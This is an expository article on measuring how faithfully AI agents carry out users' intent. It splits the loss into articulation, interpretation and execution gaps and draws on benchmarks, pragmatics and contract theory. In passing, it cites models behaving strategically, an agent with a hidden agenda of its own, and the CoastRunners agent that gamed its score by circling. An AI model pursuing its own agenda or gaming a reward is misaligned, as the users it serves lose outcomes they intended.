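# Measuring how well AI agents turn people's instructions into the outcomes they intend

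## From what a person wants to what an agent does

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools or by changing files, accounts or other parts of the world, though the field has not settled on one definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, notes that OpenAI stresses how independently an agent works for someone, while Anthropic stresses the control that a language model keeps over its own steps and tools. Under either definition, a person describes a task in words and gets back a result. It is harder to measure whether the result matches what the person wanted than whether the agent finished the task, partly because two people can use the same words and want different things.

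Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight". She would hate a very long layover but does not think to say so. Another traveller sends the same sentence but would not mind an eleven-hour layover if it saved him £40. Each of them is a user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts (economists say "principal"). The sentence is the instruction. The context is the user's knowledge, circumstances, history and data, of which the agent sees only a part, perhaps a calendar and a saved payment card. The intent is the result the user wants, including any limits on how the agent achieves it. The outcome is what the agent produces, in this case a ticket and a charge. An instruction is underspecified, as this one is, when it fits several outcomes and the user prefers some to others.

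Two benchmarks include very similar situations. In *UserBench* (2025), a language model plays the traveller. One traveller says they get "restless with long layovers" and prefer a shorter, more expensive journey, but only after the agent asks. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes a cheapest option that fails one of the user's requirements, so the correct choice is the cheapest option that meets it. In 46% of its situations, the deciding attribute appears only on a details page. In 12%, nothing within the budget qualifies, so the agent should book nothing and tell the user.

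### The notation and the three gaps

A user with intent θ writes an instruction m. The agent sees m and the visible context c, and produces an outcome y, which includes the agent's conduct. Conduct is included because a user might be satisfied with a cheap flight but object that the agent gave her passport details to a dubious website to get the fare. A function F(y; θ) scores intent fidelity, or how closely y matches θ, from 0 to 1.

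Nobody who has only the words and the visible context can be sure what θ is. The best that any reader could do is to choose the outcome with the highest expected score:

V(m, c) = max over y of E[F(y; θ) | m, c]

The expectation is over all the intents that a person who wrote m in context c might have had. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a theoretical study of when a language model should query its user, has a concept close to V called the "optimal response", which is the policy with the highest expected utility given the preferences the user has revealed so far.

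In an example with invented numbers, three flights are available, and the instruction and visible context make each kind of traveller equally likely to be asking.

| Flight | Score for the traveller who hates long layovers | Score for the traveller who does not mind them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, 11-hour layover | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| £25 more, 5-hour layover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| £40 more, 1-hour layover | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

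If the agent knew who was asking, it could score 1.0 every time. Without that knowledge the best choice is the flight with the one-hour layover, so V is 0.8. Now suppose that the agent settles on the five-hour layover as a compromise, a plan worth 0.7. At the checkout it then fails to untick a paid extra that neither traveller wanted, which costs 0.1 with both of them, and the executed result is worth 0.6. The total shortfall of 0.4 has three parts:

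- The articulation gap, 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, is the fidelity lost because the instruction and the visible context do not convey all of the intent.
- The interpretation gap, 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, is the fidelity lost because the agent infers less from them than they allow.
- The execution gap, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, is the fidelity lost because the agent fails to carry out what it set out to do.

This split is a working tool for this reference, not an established standard. The articulation gap is related to an older concept in decision theory, the expected value of perfect information, which is the difference in expected results between choosing with full knowledge and choosing under uncertainty. This difference can never be negative, because a reader who knew the intent could always do at least as well as one who did not.

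The gaps are averages, and an individual's gaps can differ from them or even be negative. The best reading would have given the traveller who hates layovers her ideal flight, so her articulation gap is zero and her interpretation gap is 0.4. The other traveller gets 0.8 from the agent's compromise but would have got only 0.6 from the best reading, so his interpretation gap is −0.2. A single user's bad experience is therefore weak evidence about how well the agent reads instructions in general.

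V also differs from the shortcut of guessing the user's most likely preference and acting on that guess. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a study of agents that act in physical surroundings, formulates the problem as inferring the most probable hidden preference from the instruction, past demonstrations and the current environment, then picking the action that suits it. This works well when the evidence is decisive but can go wrong otherwise. If 40% of travellers hate long layovers, the most likely guess is that the user does not mind them. An agent acting on that guess books the cheapest flight, which averages 0.68, although the flight with the one-hour layover would have averaged 0.76.

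All of this assumes an agent that is trying to serve the user. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate has motives of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, although it cites experiments in which models behaved strategically. It adds that an agent without such motives can still depart from the true goal by optimising a badly stated objective. In the notation above, an agent with its own agenda would choose a worse plan, and the loss would be counted in the interpretation gap, so the gap cannot distinguish an agent that misread the user from one that read her correctly and did something else.

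The closest published analogue is a robotics study, *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which separates an information gap from an execution gap in vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and words into robot movements. Xu and Wu ran 120 simulated tasks, varying only the instruction. The strongest of their three models succeeded in 38.0% of runs when the command spelled out every action, object and destination, and in 22.8% when it gave only the purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color". They call this 15.2-point difference the information gap. It combines what this section calls articulation and interpretation, because the experiment does not establish how much of the missing detail an ideal reader could have inferred from the scene. Much of the failure had causes other than missing information. Even with a complete command, 62% of the strongest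 model's runs failed, and sending another model the steps of a longer task one at a time, with no information added, raised its success rate from 8.2% to 19.5%.

### What a completion score leaves out

Most benchmarks report task completion. A program or a model judge (a language model that grades work against written criteria) checks whether the final state meets a specification. In the flight example, the obvious check is whether the agent booked a ticket at the lowest available fare. An agent that books the flight with the eleven-hour layover passes for both travellers, even though that outcome is worth 0.2 to one of them. It would fail if it booked the more expensive flight she would have chosen.

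Grading by fidelity removes that error but still does not show where the loss occurs. An agent that took "cheapest" literally and booked the eleven-hour layover without error would average 0.6, the same as the agent that chose the compromise but left the extra ticked. The literal agent has an interpretation gap of 0.2 and no execution gap, so better handling of checkout pages would help the other agent but not this one. Both also have an articulation gap of 0.2, which closes only if the agent learns more about the user, for instance by asking.

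Experiments with real systems support this. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants while keeping the task and expected outcome fixed. When the assistant used a keyword search, long-winded requests lowered answer accuracy by 26 points, mainly because the extra words pushed the relevant email out of the top five results. Indirect requests lowered accuracy even when the search had found the right email. An end-to-end score counts both failures as wrong answers, so it can't show whether to improve the search tool or the model that reads the results.

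*AM-Bench* (2026) removes parts of a task description or makes them ambiguous, then scores completion, compliance with constraints and overall success separately. Completion was 57.2 percentage points lower when the goal was missing or ambiguous than when the description was full, whereas underspecified constraints mainly reduced compliance. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, but in some conditions it raised completion. An agent that isn't told about the layover limit, for example, has an easier task to complete.

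Finding where a loss arose requires examining the run itself. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes first confirming that the agent really failed, then looking for the earliest decisive error. It separates failures of goal interpretation and strategy from failures to carry out a plausible intent. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, label each requirement instead. They had language models play users with different backgrounds and put 74 web tasks into their own words. They then recorded whether the user raised each requirement, whether the agent acted on it and whether the result met it. Of 1,230 runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never raised. In 2.1% the agent ignored something the user had raised, and in 59.9% it acted on what the user had said but still got something wrong.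 The remaining 20.9% ended before the final step.

These labels match the three gaps only roughly. A requirement the user never raised looks like an articulation loss, but a good reader might have guessed it. An agent that acts on a requirement and misses it may have misunderstood it or made a mistake while carrying it out, so the largest category covers both interpretation and execution. The shares also come from simulated users, and real people may leave out different things.

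In more than half of the runs that ended early, the simulated user had asked the agent to stop, usually to review a draft. In one of these runs, a retired user wanted a fixed price confirmed before any job offer went out. The agent held the offer back, and the checker marked the run as a failure, but the user rated it five out of five. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a similar travel episode, in which the assistant named the lowest-cost matching hotel and the cheapest flight with a moderate connection, then left the choice to the traveller. It earned no reward because the scoring credits only options that the assistant formally records.

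Some benchmark designers deliberately exclude individual preferences from grading. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes requirements that a user would reasonably expect without stating them, such as cold-weather advice for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, but its definition of completion excludes the user's subjective satisfaction and unexpressed preferences. This keeps grading consistent and is defensible for comparing agents. However, an agent that books the same ticket for two travellers who gave the same instruction gets the same grade for both, even if only one of them is satisfied.

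Even so, an agent may not disregard the words of an instruction. The man who does not mind layovers said "cheapest" and meant it, and an agent that spends his £40 on a shorter journey because other travellers tend to like one has overridden a plain instruction. How far the words should bind the agent depends on what counts as intended, and accounts of that differ.

### What it would mean for a measure to generalise

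A claim that a score "generalises" can mean that it holds for new users, new tasks or new agents, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

A score generalises to new users if, with the same tasks and agent, it also holds for people who have other intents, wording and circumstances. In the flight example, the best interpretation of the instruction is the cheapest ticket if fewer than a third of travellers hate long layovers, and the flight with the one-hour layover if more than a third do. An agent that always books the cheapest ticket can therefore score well in one population and poorly in another.

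A score generalises to new tasks if it still holds when the same people ask the same agent for something else. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to a customer's requirement, measures a narrow version of this by subtracting fidelity on unseen cases from fidelity on the cases available during development. The unseen cases still fall under the same requirement, so the test does not show whether an agent that books flights well can also be trusted to prepare a tax return.

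A measure developed on some agents may not mean the same thing for new ones. Xu and Wu found the same broad pattern in all three of their robot models, which is encouraging, but the details varied. Returning the robot's arm to its starting position between commands added 11.8 points for one model and 5.8 for another. Someone who diagnoses a problem in one agent may therefore misjudge how much another would gain from the same repair.

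Differences between users matter more when agents spend money, send messages and negotiate than when they only give advice. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these actions make agents delegates and no longer just tools. It defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. The paper calls for robust metrics to track real-world disparities in the availability, quality and quantity of agents, and suggests indicators such as deployment rates by income decile and geography, and the performance gap between free and premium agents on standardised tasks.

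The paper is a framework and a research agenda, so it does not show how large these disparities are. Its account of quality also concerns properties of the agent, such as reliability, tool use and core intelligence, whereas the two travellers get different value from the same agent. Sharp and colleagues do recognise that equal formal access can bring unequal benefits, because users differ in domain knowledge and in their ability to use agents strategically. They add that people with few alternatives are likely to depend on agents more heavily. But comparing free and premium agents on standardised tasks would miss differences between users if every task had one fixed wording. Sharp and colleagues expect specialised technical skill to matter less as people come to delegate in ordinary language. That may happen, although "book the cheapest flight" is already ordinary language, and testing the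 prediction would require keeping the agent fixed and varying the user.

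## Why an instruction rarely contains the whole goal

A traveller who hates long layovers may tell an agent to "book the cheapest flight" without mentioning them, for any of several reasons. She may think it goes without saying. She may not have realised that airlines sell flights with eleven-hour layovers. She may find some journeys unbearable but be unable to explain which, or she may have no opinion until she learns that avoiding the wait costs £40. The agent receives the same words in every case, but the remedies differ. Her past bookings would help if she had taken her dislike for granted, but much less if she hadn't yet formed a view.

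### Knowledge the speaker takes for granted

Suppose a woman tells her assistant of two years, "Book the usual place for Friday." The assistant already knows which restaurant she means, what time she eats and that her regular guest is vegetarian, so she doesn't need to say more, and spelling out the address would be odd.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners understand more than a speaker says. He started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*. Listeners can therefore infer things from the way a person speaks that the words don't state, which Grice called conversational implicature. For example, when someone asks "Could you close the door?", people close it instead of answering "yes". The entry also describes his two rules about quantity, which are to be as informative as the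 conversation requires and no more informative than that.

A speaker who follows the rule against saying too much leaves out whatever she believes the listener already knows. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term "common ground" for this mutual knowledge, along with shared beliefs and assumptions. A speaker can easily misjudge how much common ground she has with an agent, because the model behind it may have processed a great deal of text about restaurants but none about her own.

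People normally catch such misjudgements as they talk. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) found that two people repair and expand a phrase until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. In the easiest case, the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. An agent that starts work as soon as a user says "the usual place" signals the same acceptance, even if its context doesn't mention a restaurant.

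Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of common ground to AI agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. By this they mean practical agreement about goals and methods, not human-like understanding. In one of their examples, an agent fixes a bug in shared code without understanding that the new version must still work with older ones. They stress that users need a way to check what an agent has understood, because stating a goal achieves little if the agent misreads or ignores it.

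This kind of omission counts towards the articulation gap only when the agent has no other way to get the missing information. If an agent picks the wrong restaurant, for example, the loss is an interpretation gap when the agent could read two years of the user's bookings, and an articulation gap when those bookings exist only in the user's memory. The size of the articulation gap therefore depends partly on what the agent's designers let it access.

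### Contingencies that nobody lists

The instruction "Move these boxes to the other side of the room" doesn't cover what to do if a vase later appears in the way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this example from earlier work on AI safety and compares it with a problem that economists and lawyers know from contracts. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but real contracts fall far short of that. When a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means the deal to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though the terms seem complete.

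Some of these gaps exist because nobody foresaw the circumstance or could describe it unambiguously, while others are deliberate. Adding a line about layovers to a flight request benefits the user only if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that it matters, outweighs the effort of thinking of it and writing it down. Leaving it out can be sensible when the user can simply ask again after a bad answer, but is less so when the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

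Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors in reward functions, the numerical scores that designers use to train a system, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, on the grounds that nobody can list every possible outcome and assign the right reward to each. A one-line request covers even less than a reward function does, although the model that receives it has already learned in training about many of the things the request leaves out.

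A human mover would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms in her contract, which come from law and custom. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. She also knows the limits of her duties and would not expect to finish the job if the client locked her out.

Adding "don't break anything" to the instruction would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may also be sacred, and the patients may believe that knocking it over will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can find out which norms apply, as the mover does, rather than systems with one community's norms built in.

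They also draw a less obvious lesson from the economics of pay. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, which are easy to measure, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Weakening or dropping the incentive can be better. In the flight example, price is like test scores because it is the easiest part of a good journey to name. The two travellers might have done better with a vaguer request for a sensible flight than with "cheapest" taken literally.

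### Preferences that people struggle to describe

Someone who asks an agent to "edit this letter so that it sounds like me" may spot a wrong sentence at once but be unable to state the rule it breaks. The agent would probably learn more from her past letters than from her description of her style. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a version of this idea with gambles, where a person's later choices provide a check.

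Ellis and Huang had 267 subjects each make 13 choices between two lotteries. The subjects then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had a reason to write it well, because an agent's picks could decide their bonus. They had to spend at least a minute on the prompt and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw the person's 13 choices, the other saw the prompt, and each predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs of lotteries. The subjects also chose from the new pairs themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these choices to grade the agents.

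Some pairs of lotteries were easy to choose between. In one, a lottery paying $4 or $2 was paired with one that paid $3 or $1 and had a lower chance of its larger prize. Other pairs had no obviously better option. A third group tested for well-known departures from expected utility theory, the standard economic model, in which people weigh the value of each prize by its probability. For example, someone might prefer a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4, but then prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference should not change.

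The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly, averaged over people. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

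The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant and appeared in all three groups of questions. Two choices were enough to match the average prompt if they came from the hard questions or from those that test the theory, but not if they came from the easy questions, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

To find out whether the problem lay in how the prompts were written or how they were read, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person from the same 13 choices and under the same instructions. Claude's prompts did significantly better than the human ones, and their match rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the choices, so text could carry most of the information. The human prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the human prompts,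 while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

Results varied a lot from person to person. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. A quarter of subjects showed no departures from expected utility in the first round, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional departure, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a fall of 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more to explain. Someone who gives extra weight to small probabilities would have to describe that as well as how much she values different sums, which is all that someone who follows the theory needs to convey. The gap between the agents was smaller for people who were patient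 or comfortable with AI. This may reflect machine fluency, a person's ability to instruct an agent so that it serves her objective, which also matters when agents negotiate.

Subjects also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. Those who chose the prompt tended to expect it to do better, when on average it did worse, and those who chose the data overestimated how much better it would do.

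The main results were similar when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, except that prompts written by GPT-5.4 scored 71% and no longer beat the human ones. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts instead, so the advantage of Claude's prompts can't be explained just by models working better from prompts they wrote themselves.

### How much of the articulation gap this measures

Three points out of a hundred is about 0.4 of a question per person. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, using the prompt added 0.8 of a question and using their choices added 1.2. People's own words therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain from their choices, which is fairly good for a couple of sentences.

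The three points are also not the articulation gap itself, which is the distance from the prompt to full knowledge of what the person wants. The experiment compares two incomplete sources. To work out the distance to full knowledge, one would need to know how high a match rate could possibly go, and nobody reaches 100% when people are inconsistent. Ellis and Huang have no direct measure of this because no subject answered the same question twice. The nearest thing is in an April version of the paper, which had 147 subjects. There they fitted this model to each person's first 13 choices:

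P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU is a lottery's expected utility given the person's risk aversion, and μ is how reliably she picks the better lottery. For the median subject, the model gave one option more than a 75% chance of being chosen on only eight of the 13 questions. Some of that uncertainty may come from the model fitting people badly.

The experiment that supplied four of the hard pairs in the first round provides better evidence. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students the same questions three times, spaced well apart. Almost nobody changed their answer on easy questions, but between 39% and 51% did on each hard question. With two options, a student who changed gave one answer twice and the other once, so two of that student's answers picked at random would agree a third of the time. Averaged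 across all the students, two answers from the same student to the same hard question agreed between 66% and 74% of the time. On the hard questions in Ellis and Huang's study, the agents matched people 66% of the time with the prompt and 69% with the choices. The agents therefore predicted people's answers about as well as those people's own earlier answers might have.

The comparison is rough, since the subjects and the exact lotteries differed. An agent can also predict a person's choices more often than she repeats them. Someone who picks A 70% of the time repeats her previous choice only 58% of the time, but an agent that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. Still, there was probably much less room for improvement on the hard questions than a score of 69% suggests.

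Inconsistency can also hide part of the difference between the agents. If each hard answer had an 18% chance of being a random slip, two answers to the same question would agree about 70% of the time, and a real difference of nearly five points would be measured as three. This noise would not create a difference on average, but it makes the delegation result harder to interpret. With 13 questions, a single lucky answer can make an agent "better" for someone, so a subject could choose the agent that suits her best and still be counted as having chosen wrongly.

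The experiment also doesn't establish that people were unable to describe their preferences, because they may not have bothered to try. Someone with a minute to fill and a small bonus at stake might write a prompt of 239 characters, and the smaller gap among patient people also fits that explanation. Paying some subjects much more for an accurate prompt would help to distinguish inability from lack of effort.

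Choices also had an advantage because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A sentence such as "I hate losing money I was sure of" might help an agent choose an insurance policy, while 13 lottery choices might not. The gap could be larger or smaller outside gambling. For example, flights have more features to describe than lotteries, but most people find it easier to talk about layovers than about their attitude to risk.

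### Preferences that are not settled yet

Someone who asks an agent to "find me a flat near the station" may discover at the third viewing that she cares more about light than about space. She could not have told the agent this at the start because she did not know it yet. Similarly, the parties to a contract may leave terms open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this planned renegotiation.

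The notation F(y; θ) assumes that the user's intent, θ, already exists when she writes the instruction. If her intent forms as she sees the options, a flat that scores badly against it on Monday can score well by Friday.

Agranov and Ortoleva found that people can lack one fixed answer even when they have all the facts. In a later part of the experiment, they asked the students each question three times in a row and told them so, yet 71% changed an answer at least once. Most of those who did said afterwards that it was deliberate, often to hedge between the options. At least once, 29% of the students paid a small fee to have a coin decide. In short follow-up experiments with other subjects, 34% changed their answers about whether to receive money sooner or later, and 42% changed their answers about how to divide money between people. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, subjects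 could choose a mixture of two options, and most did so in most questions.

None of this evidence quite matches the flat-hunter's situation. Agranov and Ortoleva considered whether their students were discovering their preferences during the experiment, and rejected the idea because so many were still changing their answers late on. But the students could see everything about a lottery on the first screen, so they had little to discover. A fair test would reveal the options' features gradually, as flat viewings do, and record what people want at each stage.

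### Whether longer prompts help

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding more to instructions makes up for what they leave out, using the standing prompts that developers write for applications. In its example, a trip adviser's prompt covers tone, budgets and dietary restrictions but not visas or weather, so a customer who asks for a week in China in July may or may not hear about either.

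Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and checked the output against all 20, mostly with a model judge that agreed with human graders 95.6% of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as a weather warning.

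A model that meets an unstated requirement today may stop meeting it after an update. When developers moved to a newer version of a model, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, a change developers might easily miss if they had never asked for skimmable text.

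Stating every requirement caused a different problem: the models followed each one less reliably. They followed single requirements 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but those conflicts don't explain many of the failures. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

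Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state, and tested the results on Llama 3.3. The chosen prompts were just over half as long and met an average of 3.8 percentage points more of the full list. About three-quarters of that gain came from product descriptions, where the score rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. The score for trip advice barely changed. The results suggest that shorter prompts can do as well as long ones if the person writing them knows which requirements the model would meet without being told, but most users don't know this.

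A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much of the articulation gap it closes. Ellis and Huang's best prompts, written by Claude, were more than six times as long as the human ones, but they described one person's attitude to risk for one type of decision. Yang and colleagues' long prompts instead listed many separate demands. Length can also come from words that add no information, as in the long-winded requests that Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested.

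These figures apply to developers' prompts and to models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can probably follow more demands at once. Yang and colleagues also kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, so a response that misses one may still satisfy a user. They regard underspecification as less serious for ordinary users, who can try again until they get a good response. That holds for advice, but someone whose agent has already bought the wrong ticket may not be able to try again.

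### Whether stronger models will infer the rest

Some of this problem may be temporary. People understand one another through implicature and implied terms, and models are getting better at this. Of Yang and colleagues' three models, the one built for step-by-step reasoning guessed unstated requirements about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. Many of the requirements that models missed are things most people would want. Nearly every visitor to China in July would like to know about the weather, and a better model could learn to mention it without knowing anything about the particular visitor. Ellis and Huang's agent got 65% of choices right while knowing nothing about the person.

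Better models can also make better use of the context they have, though extra context does not automatically help. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the prompt and the choices, which pointed to different answers in a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude sided with the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, even though the prompt was less accurate overall. In the April version of the paper, the agent with both sources did significantly worse than the one that saw only the choices. That loss is an interpretation gap, so a model that interprets the context better could in principle remove it.

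The articulation gap is another matter. In the notation used for the flight example, it is

E[max over y of F(y; θ)] − V(m, c)

where V(m, c) is the best average score open to any reader. Nothing in the expression depends on the agent. If two travellers send the same words and show the agent the same context, no amount of intelligence lets it tell them apart. The same goes for facts. An agent can't infer that a traveller's passport expires next month if that appears nowhere in its context. It can ask her, or get permission to look at her documents, but then it is working from a larger context and the gap itself has changed.

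Ellis and Huang's results offer some support for this reply. Claude scored nine points higher when it saw a person's choices than when it knew nothing about her, which suggests that people's tastes differed in ways a good general guess could not cover. With those choices, Claude did no better than a simple economic model that used two numbers to describe each person. Its remaining errors may therefore come more from limited information and people's inconsistency than from poor reasoning.

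Better models can supply the unstated requirements that nearly everyone shares, but not those that vary from person to person without any visible sign. The practical disagreement is about how many requirements are of each kind. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much users disagree about each requirement, so their figures do not settle the question. To find out, researchers could give many people the same request, ask each of them which unstated requirements matter, and then check how much of the disagreement the agent could have predicted from the context it had.

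## Establishing what the user intended

A fidelity score compares an outcome with the user's intent, so computing it requires knowing that intent. The flight example used two invented travellers whose tastes were given, but a real traveller's intent isn't recorded anywhere. Even with an hour to question her, a researcher would have to decide whether to ask about what she said, what she meant, what she usually buys or what would be good for her, because each can lead to a different choice of flight.

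### Four standards for one booking

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats these as separate goals that designers could give an AI system. Suppose the traveller who hates long layovers is flying out to start a new job and says "book the cheapest flight". She bought the cheapest ticket on each of her last five trips, mainly because the booking site lists it first, and regretted it each time. She doesn't know that passport control at the connecting airport often takes more than an hour.

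| Standard | What the agent should do | Flight that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she says | Cheapest, 11-hour layover |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | £40 more, 1-hour layover |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Cheapest, 11-hour layover |
| Interests | What is best for her | £25 more, 5-hour layover |

Scoring against the instruction is practical because the words are on record and two graders will rarely disagree about which ticket was cheapest. It also penalises agents that override the user on a guess. Gabriel objects that following a request literally can defeat its purpose. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score earned a high score by going round in circles and never finished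 the race.

Expressed intentions avoid this, and Gabriel reports that many researchers aim for them. The name is slightly misleading, since much of what the agent has to grasp is never expressed, such as that it shouldn't destroy property while carrying out the task. This standard is the closest to intent as θ represents it. Its weakness is that people can intend harm, or intend something because they are misinformed. The traveller, for example, intends to get the one-hour connection, which she may well miss.

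Revealed preferences are inferred from what people have already done, without asking them questions. Ellis and Huang graded their agents this way, against choices the agents had not seen. But many sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour. Someone who bought five cheap tickets might like airports, might have been short of money or might never have looked past the first search result. Past behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, and that those who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that preferences are therefore useful evidence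 about those things but not the target itself.

Scoring an agent against users' interests protects users who lack information. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the basics of well-being, such as health and security, than about which goals are rational. That agreement doesn't extend to whether four hours in an airport are worth £15. Acts such as theft can also be in a person's interest without being right. Gabriel therefore considers two further standards: what the user would want if she were rational and informed, and what the agent morally ought to do. He favours principles that combine the user's direction with limits on what the agent may do.

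A fidelity score naturally compares the outcome with what the user intended, but evaluators should record more than that. An agent that books the one-hour connection without mentioning passport control has done what the traveller meant but served her badly. Recording separately whether the agent should have warned her would capture this failure without changing what the score means.

### Giving people a goal

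Researchers can supply an intention instead of having to discover one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service agents at a simulated shop and airline. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The script also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle, refund her credit card and tell her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

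A program then compares the shop's final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database matches and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the figures. Both are otherwise 0, so an agent that makes the right refund but omits a figure gets nothing. The conversation itself can take any course.

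Yao and colleagues had to write each script so that only one database was correct. If a script doesn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose different cards on different runs. They drafted each script, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the script until they were confident that no ambiguity remained. They ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times and checked every task where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

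The check covers only part of the intent, because it ignores most of the agent's conduct. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could earn full marks even if it broke the shop's policy by issuing a refund the customer had not confirmed. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to make such tests broader and harder, keeps the final-state check for simplicity and comparability but notes that it also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Requiring one correct result also excludes requests that several results would satisfy. And because the customer's goal is already in words, the customer could just repeat it to the agent.

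A target is harder to pass on to the AI when it is a picture. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,893 people one of 15 target pictures and up to 25 minutes to reproduce it by prompting an image generator. Each person wrote at least ten prompts and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures have similar lists. They measured how similar each image's list was to the target's, and averaged over ten images per prompt because the same prompt can produce different images.

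People randomly assigned to DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those assigned to DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models to find out how much of the difference came from the model.

| Prompts written for | Run on | Similarity compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |
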